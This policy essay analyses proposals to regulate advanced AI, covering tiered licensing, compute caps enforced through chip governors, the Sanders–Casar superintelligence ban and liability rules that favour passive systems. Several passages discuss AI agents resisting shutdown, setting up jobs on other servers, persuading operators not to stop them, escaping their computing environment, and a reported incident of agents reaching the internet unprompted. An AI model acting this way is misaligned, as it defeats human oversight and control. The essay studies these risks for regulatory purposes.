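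The Institute instead wanted a mathematical proof for tier 3 systems. In formal verification, engineers write down exactly what a program must or must not do, then prove that it complies for every possible input. For a tier 3 system, this would include proving that it will never resist being switched off. Aguirre says that engineers can currently do this only for quite short programs and simple properties, and he hopes that AI tools for writing proofs will make it possible for much longer programs.

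The agent that repaired the online shop's software has a scaffold of ordinary code, so engineers might prove that the scaffold passes on no further commands once a stop signal arrives. The proof would not rule out that the agent had already set up a job on another server, or had persuaded the shop's manager not to press the button. To cover those cases, the engineers would have to define "resist" mathematically, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky raised about "only show the plan". The Institute proposes to stop deploying unverifiable neural networks and have AI write programs that come with proofs. Those programs could still include the algorithms a network had learned.

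The March version replaces the proof with a safety case and adds alignment with human values to the list of specifications. A computer can check a proof, but officials have to judge a safety case, and they will usually know less about the system than its developer does. However, a rule that demands a proof nobody can write amounts to a ban, and a safety case gives developers something to work towards. A safety case also makes it easier for a regulator under commercial pressure to approve a system it does not understand. Aguirre still writes that mathematical proof may be one of the few safeguards strong enough.

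### Four hard examples

AlphaFold fits the scheme easily. A biologist enters a protein's sequence, reads the predicted shape and decides what to do next. But the scheme assigns tiers by counting a system's properties, regardless of its task, so a narrow program that is expert at designing poisons would also be in tier 1. The March version allows for this by making the tier 1 requirement depend on risk and use.

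A self-driving car is autonomous but not general, so its tier depends on whether it is also strong in intelligence, which the Institute does not say. A car that drives as well as an expert is in tier 2 and needs an approved limit on its risk, while a car that drives somewhat worse is in tier 1 and, under the February rules, would face only an audit. A legislature would probably want stricter rules for the worse car, and could get them by keeping the existing road rules alongside the new standard. Aguirre likewise leaves self-driving cars under their present regulation in his liability proposals.

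A chatbot with a browser is harder to assign to a tier. A leading chatbot is general and expert, so it is in tier 2 even without web access. If it only looks up a fact and reports it, it stays in tier 2. If it reads 50 pages over an hour and writes a report, it has performed a many-step task without help. If it books a flight, it has acted in the world. The February definition joins tasks and actions with "and/or", so the long report alone could put the chatbot in tier 3. If it fills in the booking form and waits for the user to press "pay", its tier depends on whether one click counts as "significant human oversight", which the Institute does not define.

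In the last example, a developer registers a model that only answers questions, gets its tier 2 assessment approved and sells it. A customer then wraps the model in an agent loop, a short program that passes its answers to other software, returns the results to the model and asks it what to do next. The combination is general, expert and autonomous, so it belongs in tier 3. The question is whether the developer or the customer has broken the rule.

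Under the February wording, a system has strong autonomy if it "is able to perform" many-step tasks without significant oversight. A developer can argue that its model is not able to, because the model does nothing until someone sends it a question. On that reading, a customer who builds an agent from the model has deployed an uncertified tier 3 system. But customers are numerous and hard to find. If a small firm gains $50,000 a year from its home-made agent and the regulator catches one such firm in a thousand, the compliance condition requires a fine above $50 million to deter it, which the firm could never pay. The customer also could not get its agent certified, because it has no access to the model's internal workings.

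Aguirre's appendix closes this gap by also counting autonomy as strong if the system "can easily be made to perform" such tasks. This makes the developer responsible, and officials can easily detect such systems by buying access to the model and writing the loop themselves. *Keep the Future Human* takes the same approach to liability, counting a system as passive only if it stays passive "even under modest modification".

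The drawback is that the added words probably cover every leading chatbot. Both versions use o3 as an example of strong intelligence, and the Institute counted only two strong properties when it placed the model in tier 2. When METR tested o3 inside a scaffold, o3's time horizon was well over an hour. If a scaffold that outside testers can build is enough to count as "easily", o3 was already in tier 3 when Aguirre published his appendix. GPT-4 presumably remains an example of weak autonomy because it could not complete many long tasks even in a loop.

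Aguirre wants to allow smart, general and passive systems, which he calls "oracles". To keep such a system in tier 2 under his wording, a developer would have to make the loop hard to build, for example by selling access only through a chat window and limiting how fast users can ask questions. Customers could then no longer use the system inside their own software. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download could not impose these limits, and Aguirre accepts that users can probably remove any safety measures built into the model. An open model that is good at long tasks would therefore always count as autonomous.

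### Asking a tool to build an agent

Another reader of Tegmark's essay raised a problem that remains even if customers never modify the model. The reader argued that a controllable tool can help someone build an uncontrollable agent, and that a harmless but highly capable assistant is "one query away from outputting world-ending code". Tegmark replied that reasonable standards would presumably ban completely unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones, which could still be very helpful. He asked what standards the reader would propose, since politicians wanted to know.

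The reply concedes that controlling a system's own actions is not enough. A regulator would also have to restrict what the assistant tells people, which is hard because the code for an agent loop looks like ordinary code. An assistant that could repair the shop's software could almost certainly write the loop. Restricting the other ingredients of a dangerous agent is more plausible. A person who asks an assistant how to train a powerful new model still needs a great many chips, so a compute cap offers some protection even if the assistant answers. The cap does not help if a capable model already exists and needs only the loop.

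### Banning precursors

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025), written by a lawyer who studies AI safety, questions whether campaigners' definitions would work in court. Some proposals would ban AI companies from developing anything that could cause human extinction, but such a rule could not be applied until the harm had happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it. The essay argues that the law should name precursors, meaning measurable features that make the outcome possible. Nuclear agreements use figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can act on long before anyone has a bomb. For AI, the essay suggests, only as illustrations, the ability to replicate without human help, to acquire resources on a large scale or to deceive systematically.

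Others have asked whether vague definitions are a problem, since courts use them all the time. The lawyer replies that society survives a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, and that the threat of prison discourages people from testing the boundary. A ban on AGI would probably be enforced with fines, so companies would treat it as they treat tax law, staying within the letter while achieving most of what the legislature meant to prevent. The essay's guess is that they might get around 80 per cent of the ban.

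The Institute's scheme avoids the main objection because developers must satisfy the authorities before deployment and, in the upper tiers, before training. Its weakness is that it doesn't quantify "many-step", "complex" or "significant", and whether a product falls in tier 2 or tier 3 could be worth billions to its maker.

METR's time horizon is an obvious candidate for a numerical threshold, but it would be hard to write into law. If the law treated autonomy as strong above a horizon of one hour, Claude Opus 4.5 would be well over the line on the 50 per cent horizon and under it on the 80 per cent horizon. The result would also depend on the scaffold and the choice of tasks, whereas a threshold of eight kilograms of plutonium does not depend on who does the weighing. The lawyer expects that if specialists do not settle on measures of capability, policymakers will choose compute, which is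 easier to measure but which companies will learn to work around.

### Superintelligence and self-written code

ControlAI, a campaign group, published *A Narrow Path* (2024) at about the same time as Tegmark's essay, and he cited it as a model for international coordination. Under its three-phase plan, countries would first pass laws to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, then create international institutions to keep those laws from collapsing under rivalry, and finally develop a science of intelligence that would allow powerful AI under human control. The laws would prevent AI systems from improving other AI systems, breaking out of their computing environment, operating without limits their developers can establish in advance, or reaching superhuman ability at general tasks.

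In *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, ControlAI's director said he wants people to keep AI "as a tool". Yet he expected most labour to be automated even without superintelligence. He would accept an agent that ran a company's accounts unsupervised if it stayed within the limits of the Narrow Path plan. Ordinary businesses would therefore give up much less than under a rule that required a person to approve decisions, while frontier AI companies would give up the most.

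The plan also has a definition problem. ControlAI limited its rule on AI improving AI to "found systems", which developers produce by mathematical optimisation instead of writing the code by hand, and argued that this would leave most software unaffected. A forum reader pointed out that developers make ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system this way.

ControlAI's later proposals are closer to what the lawyer asked for. *The Direct Institutional Plan* would prohibit precursors such as automated AI research and hacking, and would require a company to show, before running a system, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. In *2025 AI Action Plan Comments*, ControlAI (2025) asked the American government to license frontier developers and ban unauthorised replication, escape from the computing environment and autonomous self-improvement. A tester could look for these named capabilities,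 though a regulator would still have to decide how much of each is too much.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, sorts AI systems into five levels of autonomy by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths in the program. At the third, it chooses which tool to use and with what inputs, and at the fourth it decides whether to continue. The paper opposes only the fifth level, which it defines as systems that write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". It accepts semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control.

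Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research papers, product descriptions and news reports to assess how greater autonomy affects values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They conclude that risks to people grow as users cede control, and found "no clear benefit" from full autonomy. They argue from plausible mechanisms and examples, but do not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm. The productivity figures from software companies also make "no clear benefit" difficult to defend for programming agents.

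The strongest point, which concerns security, is that up to the fourth level developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may find a way around such limits that the developers did not foresee.

Their levels are easier to check than the Institute's, because an inspector can read the scaffold and see what it lets the model do. The fixed chain of prompts that repaired the surname fault is near the bottom. A passive model in a customer's loop is at the fourth level if it can use only a fixed set of tools, and would stay legal even if it ran for months with nobody watching. The coding agent that edited the shop's software and ran it to see what broke was writing and executing new code. If doing that always puts an agent at the top level, a ban would cover the agents that programmers use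 most, but it would not cover most of them if a restricted computing environment counts as a "predefined constraint".

### Where the law stands

No jurisdiction appears to have written the Institute's tiers or its definition of Tool AI into law. ControlAI has drafted bills for Britain and the United States. The nearest existing model for a ban is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits practices such as manipulating people, scoring them by social behaviour and inferring emotions at work or school. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* points out that the article prohibits companies from selling or using such systems but not from building them internally, and that the penalties are mainly fines. Article 5 defines the prohibited practices by what a system does to people, so it does not prohibit an agent for working for days without supervision. The Institute's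 scheme would require the developer of such an agent to register before training if the agent was also general or expert, and to obtain approval for a safety plan if it was both.

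## Compute limits and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The top tier of the Future of Life Institute's scheme prohibits any model that exceeds a compute cap. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes starting caps of 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations) for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running.

The Nvidia H100, a chip AI companies commonly used when Aguirre was writing, performs about 10^15 operations a second, so the running cap equals the combined speed of about 100,000 H100s. Running constantly at full speed, they would reach the training cap in 10^27 ÷ 10^20 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

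Aguirre wants the caps to prevent superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which he thinks nobody could control. He chose compute because officials can measure it. Software crosses borders at almost no cost and anyone can alter it instantly, whereas AI chips are scarce, expensive and very hard to make in large numbers.

### Counting the operations behind a model

A developer could train a model with 9×10^26 FLOP, then use its answers to train a smaller model that is cheaper to run, using another 2×10^26 FLOP. This technique is called distillation. Neither training run exceeds the cap, but the accounting rule in Keep the Future Human adds the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's. The smaller model therefore counts as 1.1×10^27 FLOP and would be illegal. The total for a fine-tuned model likewise includes the original model's training, the extra training and any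 computation used to prepare the data.

The general principle is to count every computation that could have changed the model's output. If an AI system produced some of the input, the computation behind that system counts too, and the count stops only where a person changed the input significantly. Trial models that people train and then reject do not count. So a company that trains 20 candidates with 10^26 FLOP each and has its researchers choose the best would report 10^26. If a program made the choice, the rule implies that all 20 runs would count, and the company would be over the cap.

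The principle may apply more widely than Aguirre intended. Developers train models on web pages, many of which now contain unedited chatbot text. On a strict reading, a new model inherits the compute of every chatbot that wrote some of that text. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and if it wrote the program that trained its successor, the successor would inherit Claude's compute as well. The count would then grow with each generation, even if no single training run got larger. That might usefully slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own, more capable successors. But an inspector would need to know which lines a person had rewritten, and could not learn that from electricity bills.

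Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP covers all the computation behind an output, including what the model uses while it works. Suppose a model trained with 5×10^26 FLOP is left to work unattended on 50,000 chips. After about 116 days, its next output would exceed the limit. If a researcher had substantially reworked the intermediate results, the count of running compute would have restarted at that point. The compute rules treat an agent differently from a tool only in this respect, and the difference matters only for very large projects. The same model running on eight chips would need nearly 2,000 years to reach the limit.

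The running cap has a similar definition problem, because it applies to a system of connected networks. Anthropic had 30,000 agents working at once. If each kept four chips busy, they would exceed the cap as one system but be far below it as 30,000 separate systems. Agents can also become connected without anyone planning it. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own in July 2026 and exchanged tens of thousands of messages.

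### Enforcement inside the chip

Aguirre would build much of the enforcement into the hardware. Each chip would hold a cryptographic key that its owner cannot read, and would use it to sign messages to a "governor" that can grant or refuse permission to compute. By default, the governor would be the company that sold the chip.

The signed messages can establish where a chip is. A station sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. If a chip had moved from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, a station in Singapore would wait at least 17 milliseconds for its reply. Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never closer.

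An allow-list would restrict which other chips a chip can connect to. Training a large model requires very fast connections among thousands of chips, so restricting connections limits the size of the cluster. Metering would let a chip perform a fixed amount of computation before it needs new permission. A week's permission for 100,000 chips amounts to about 6×10^25 FLOP, or 6 per cent of the training cap, so the governor would have many chances to stop a forbidden run. Metering also reduces the value of a stolen chip, because the chip stops working when its allowance runs out, whereas a location check only reveals that it has gone.

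Keep the Future Human argues that these controls would affect only a few companies. ASML makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures the vast majority of those chips, and Nvidia, AMD and Google do most of the design. Companies already lock hardware remotely, as Apple does with stolen phones. The obligations would begin with quarterly good-faith estimates for models above 10^25 FLOP and grow into cryptographic records attached to every output. This would make it almost certain that a violation at a large cluster in a cooperating country is caught.

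Aguirre says current chips have the hardware for a first version of the scheme, but a version that could withstand determined tampering would need new chips. He also expects complaints about privacy and surveillance, and admits that within one country the scheme would look much like nationalising computing. He considers that safer than a merger between a government and the leading AI companies.

### What Sanders and Casar would prohibit

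Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, according to Landes (2026), *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on other advanced AI.

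Sanders and Casar changed their description of superintelligence between a one-page summary and a later press release. The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the term to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. In the press release, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the system must exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity.

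The change from matching to exceeding makes a large difference. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. A prosecutor could have argued that the first wording already covered Astra. That argument is much harder to make under the later wording, though a court would still have to decide which domains count and which people to compare the system with.

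Neither wording mentions autonomy, so a system that only answered questions and left every decision to a person would be illegal if it outperformed people in most domains.

The pause depends on a compute threshold, which *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives as 10^25 training operations, one hundredth of Aguirre's cap. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This gives a president who wants AI development to resume a reason to build up the department quickly. But a president who preferred a permanent pause could leave posts vacant, and Congress could also prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department.

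After the pause, a company would need a federal charter to build advanced AI. It would submit its plans before development and obtain approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could also order a company to modify or disable a dangerous system or disconnect it from the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Disconnection is the closest the bill comes to requiring a tool-like design. A disconnected model can still answer questions, but people have to carry out any action it recommends beyond its own computers.

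The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. The lawyer's essay on AGI bans recommended naming capabilities of this kind. Any good chatbot can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one, so a ban on the capacity to deceive might cover products that millions of people use. A ban on models that deceive their own users would cover far fewer. Casar told reporters that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The department would have to read the ban narrowly to keep that promise.

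The bill's penalties are modeled on American laws against unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could lose their charters and have to hand over their technology for destruction. A firm could cover a fine with its extra revenue, but its profits cannot offset an executive's prison sentence, and destroying the technology removes the gain. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, and a company would find it hard to hide a forbidden training run from staff who wanted the law.

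The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in the then Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, but the bills are still in committee and will lapse when the present Congress ends in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Both fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

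### Where the other proposals draw the line

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a milder law in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model parameters on request. A developer that refused could not release its system and would pay at least $1 million a day. The minimum penalty for a full year would be $365 million, which is under 4 per cent of annual revenue for a company that makes $10 billion.

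The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines superintelligence so that officials can report on whether it is approaching, but it does not ban any kind of AI. To qualify, a system must meet three criteria, or be easily modified to meet them: it works autonomously for long periods toward broad objectives, it matches or exceeds people across most domains, and it may be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control. A question-answering system would not meet this definition, however capable it was. If Congress wanted a ban that did not cover tools, this definition would work better than the one Sanders and Casar chose.

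The Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed the lowest threshold in a draft international agreement published in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those above 10^22 and track AI chips to check that members complied.

| Training threshold | Proposal | What happens above it | Time for 100,000 H100s to reach it |
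|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Draft international agreement | Prohibition | 3 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | Sanders–Casar bill | Pause, then federal approval | 28 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | Aguirre's reporting rule | Registration and reporting | 28 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Federal testing | 12 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | Aguirre's cap | Prohibition | 116 days |

When Aguirre proposed a cap of 10^27 FLOP in early 2025, no company had trained a system that large. Companies seldom publish their totals, so outsiders cannot easily tell which models have passed it since. Cost is no longer a serious obstacle. Aguirre estimated, very roughly, that each of Nvidia's newest chips at the time did the work of ten H100s, and that 100 of them cost about $5 million. On those figures, 10,000 chips would cost half a billion dollars and reach the cap in the same 116 days. The cap would prohibit deployment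 as well as training, so a company whose model already exceeded it would have to withdraw a product that customers were using. The longer governments wait to adopt a cap at that level, the more products it would remove from sale.

### A small agent and a large predictor

None of these thresholds separates tools from agents. A customer could run an open model trained with 5×10^24 FLOP in a loop to repair an online shop's software every night without supervision, and only the draft international agreement would stop it. A weather model trained with 2×10^27 FLOP would exceed every threshold in the table, even if the weather service used it only to send rainfall forecasts to meteorologists.

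Aguirre calls a compute limit a blunt tool, since compute is a proxy for capability and capability is a proxy for risk. He relies on liability and the Institute's lower tiers to deal with autonomy, and he doubts that a cap would prevent a dangerous AGI unless the cap were quite low. A low cap would keep agents weak, but it would also weaken chatbots and scientific predictors, so even developers who had chosen the safer design would lose performance.

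A compute cap might even push developers towards agents if it leaves other ways of improving models unrestricted. A company that cannot train a larger model can still improve the one it has by giving it tools and running it in a loop, or by training it on whole tasks, as Mehta and colleagues did.

### How better algorithms loosen a cap

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. If algorithms improve by a factor of r each year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today will take 10^27 ÷ r^t after t years. Keep the Future Human cites a study of image recognition in which r was about 2.5. The value of r for the most capable AI systems is uncertain and could rise sharply if AI systems took over much of the research, so the table also includes assumed values of 3, 6 and 60.

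| Improvement per year | FLOP needed after two years | H100s needed to finish in 116 days | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.6×10^26 | 16,000 | 5.0 |
| 3 times | 1.1×10^26 | 11,000 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 2.8×10^25 | 2,800 | 2.6 |
| 60 times | 2.8×10^23 | 28 | 1.1 |

With threefold improvement each year, inspectors would still be looking for large buildings full of chips after two years. With 60-fold improvement each year, they would be looking for 28 chips, which would fit in a small office. The draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP would also have failed by then.

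The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the cap. Aguirre's proposed international agency would have the power to do so, but it would have to act quickly. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of advanced AI, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a resolution approving it. Aguirre notes that the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to enter into force after it was proposed. If efficiency improved threefold each year over that time, the compute needed to do what initially took 10^27 FLOP would fall to about 2×10^25 FLOP.

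Each reduction also brings smaller clusters under supervision. Aguirre cites evidence that the same performance costs about 30 per cent less each year, and he worries that the hardware needed for powerful AI could overlap with what ordinary consumers buy. The draft agreement prohibits research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This might slow the erosion of compute limits, but forbidden research is much harder to detect than a data centre, because a better algorithm can start as a few lines in a notebook.

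A fixed compute cap slows development even as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a company held at 10^27 FLOP for two years would end up with the equivalent of 9×10^27 FLOP at the original efficiency. Without the cap, it would have had larger clusters as well as the better algorithms.

Developers can also use more computation when a model runs, by letting it reason for longer or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. The fixed chain of prompts makes repeated attempts on a small scale when it drafts several corrections for the surname fault. A training threshold does not limit this computation. Under the threshold reported for the Sanders–Casar bill, a model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP would escape the pause however many chips it ran on, unless it fell under the bans on superintelligence and its precursors.

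Aguirre's running cap does apply, but it is high. A system running at the cap for one day could use 8.6×10^24 FLOP on a single problem, nearly as much as it took to train that model.

### Chips that cross a border

A company can escape a national cap by moving its training abroad. Keep the Future Human therefore proposes that the United States begin with a pause that applies to any company using US-made chips, wherever it is based. The United States would then negotiate an agreement with China and other countries able to make advanced chips. A new agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, would receive reports directly from the hardware. Members would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that refused to join.

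American export controls give some idea of how this might go. Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, was one of Nvidia's major customers and faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. According to a New York Times investigation that Lau and colleagues summarise, Commerce Department agents spent months on the case until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which it went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, about a year after handing over the case. If the chips had been metered, the governor could have withheld their next permission on the first day of suspicion, without waiting for the investigation to finish.

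But the governor in Aguirre's default arrangement is the company that sold the chip. In this case that would have been Nvidia, which earned money from Megaspeed. The Times also reported that American intelligence officials believed that a former Megaspeed executive with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. Aguirre offers a safer variant in which several governors hold keys and a minimum number of them must sign each permission. That would protect against one compromised company, and it might also reassure China, which would probably not let an American firm decide on its own when Chinese data centres run.

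Smuggling may be a smaller problem than approved exports and overseas rentals. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then. Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the H200, the main model involved. If each chip performed 10^15 operations a second, together they would reach Aguirre's training cap in about 13 days. Chinese developers had also been renting restricted chips in data centres outside China, a loophole that the department tried to close with an interim rule in November.

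A location check would not detect a rental, because the chip stays where it is allowed to be. A compute cap would work better, provided that the country hosting the data centre had adopted it, because it depends only on how much computation goes into one model, which the chip can measure whoever is paying. Export controls depend on who the customer is, and customers can hide behind other companies.

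### If a rival keeps going

Critics of a national limit argue that a rival country would overtake the country that adopted it. Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". Casar acknowledged to Roll Call that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. It also reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing.

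The objection is stronger against the Sanders–Casar bill than against Aguirre's plan. Under Aguirre's plan, the United States would announce that it might lift its pause if other countries refused to take similar steps. This would give them a reason to join and limit what the United States loses if they don't. The Sanders–Casar bill's reported conditions for ending its pause concern the new department's staff and rules, not China's actions. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls against foreign superintelligence, but American companies would stay paused during the negotiations. Congress could solve much of this problem by letting the president suspend the pause if a rival passed a stated threshold. However, a president opposed to the pause could easily abuse that power by citing weak evidence of a foreign training run.

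The Institute's more basic reply, which comes from Tegmark, is that a country gains nothing by building AGI first if it expects to lose control of it. Aguirre adds that armies have not bred cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although they probably could, and that nobody had to stop them. He concedes that attempts to keep major powers from developing a technology they strongly want have a poor record. His plan therefore requires China and the United States to each decide independently against superintelligence before any treaty can hold. Verification would then assure each country that the other was keeping to its decision.

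## Liability that favours passive systems

A compute cap treats an agent and a chatbot of the same size alike. Aguirre relies on liability, the law that decides who pays for harm, to make the agent more expensive to sell. Under this part of his plan, companies could build agents without permission, but they would have to pay for more of the damage their systems caused than companies whose systems only answered questions.

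### Who pays for the damage

Suppose the coding agent that repaired the shop's surname fault later publishes the card details of the shop's customers, who lose $10 million. One company trained the model, another built the scaffold, and the shop left the agent running overnight.

Under fault-based liability, the ordinary rule in the United States, the customers have to prove that one of these companies was careless. They might show that the developer sold the model knowing it sometimes leaked data. If every company took reasonable care, the customers bear the loss. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. American law applies this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities. *Keep the Future Human* gives the examples of transporting explosives and poisons and keeping wild animals.

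When several companies are responsible, joint and several liability lets the customers collect the whole $10 million from any one of them, and the companies then settle among themselves who owes what. Suppose a court puts 60 per cent of the blame on the scaffold's maker, which has gone bankrupt. If each company owed only its own share, the customers would lose $6 million. Under joint and several liability, the developer or the shop has to cover that $6 million.

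Aguirre wants both rules for the most dangerous systems because he expects fault to be hard to trace. Many companies may contribute to one harmful output, and nobody fully understands how the models work. He also expects lawsuits to take years and to end in fines too small to matter to the largest companies.

### Safe harbours

Keep the Future Human proposes legislation that would treat creating or operating a highly autonomous, general and capable system as an abnormally dangerous activity. The system's developer and any company hosting it would face strict, joint and several liability, but end users would not. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A judge could also order a company to halt work that posed a high risk to the public.

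A developer escapes the stricter rule if its system qualifies for any one of several safe harbours.

| Safe harbour | What the developer must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Compute at least ten times below Aguirre's caps, so at most 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP per second for running | A small open model that repairs a shop's software every night |
| Weak | Ability roughly below a human expert's at the intended tasks | A personal assistant that runs errands but has modest skills |
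| Narrow | A fixed and quite limited set of tasks | A self-driving car |
| Passive | Very limited ability to act, or to do complex many-step tasks, without direct human involvement, "even under modest modification" | A highly capable system that only answers questions |
| Demonstrably safe | A proof of safety, or an analysis showing negligible expected harm | An agent whose developer can guarantee its behaviour |

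To qualify for the safe harbour for small systems, a developer needs only credible estimates of compute. For the other safe harbours, the developer must write a safety case, which an agency or an accredited auditor must approve. A system in a safe harbour returns to the fault-based rule, so its developer still pays for harm caused by carelessness.

Strict liability for autonomous agents can lead a firm to choose a passive design without banning agents. Suppose an agent causes $300 million of accidental damage a year, and its victims can prove carelessness for a tenth of that. The firm pays $30 million under fault-based liability and $300 million under strict liability. If autonomy adds $200 million a year to profit before these payments, the agent gains the firm $170 million under fault-based liability but loses it $100 million under strict liability. Under strict liability, the firm would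 therefore do better to sell a passive version, assuming that version causes few accidents. If autonomy adds $400 million, the firm keeps the agent and compensates everyone it harms. It can also keep the agent and spend money on making it safer. The firm makes these choices with better information than a regulator setting a fine would have.

The safe harbour for passive systems assumes that answers do less damage than actions, and recent lawsuits give some reason to doubt this. By November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves or others. Florida's suit includes a strict liability claim and names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, according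 to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If ChatGPT counted as passive, Aguirre's scheme would leave such cases under the fault-based rule. He accepts that some passive systems, such as an expert virology system, need closer supervision.

### When the harm is larger than the firm

Strict liability is much weaker against a catastrophe. Suppose an agent adds $1 billion to a firm's yearly profit and has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $0.5 billion a year, so a firm liable for all the harm would still deploy the agent, expecting to gain $0.5 billion a year.

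But no firm can pay more than it has. If paying $50 billion would bankrupt this one, it loses $50 billion in a catastrophe, even if the harm is ten times as much. It therefore counts the risk as 0.001 × $50 billion, or $0.05 billion a year. The difference does not change the decision at a 0.1 per cent chance, but it does at higher ones.

| Yearly chance of the catastrophe | Expected harm | Cost the firm counts | Deploys if it must pay in full? | Deploys if it can pay only $50 billion? |
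|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.5 billion | $0.05 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5% | $2.5 billion | $0.25 billion | No | Yes |
| 1% | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | No | Yes |
| 3% | $15 billion | $1.5 billion | No | No |

The firm stops once the chance of harm exceeds 0.2 per cent if it must pay for the harm in full, but carries on until the chance reaches 2 per cent if bankruptcy limits its liability.

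Compulsory insurance could close part of this gap. If the law required cover for the whole $500 billion, the firm would pay a premium of at least $0.5 billion a year, so its costs would reflect the full risk. The insurer would have a reason to inspect the agent and to charge less for a version that asked a person before acting. However, the insurer might be unable to pay, because a fault in one model could harm all its users at once, whereas most of a car insurer's customers will not crash in the same week. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and there are none for a disaster of this kind. A requirement of $100 billion might be more realistic, but the firm's costs would then reflect only $0.1 billion a year of the risk.

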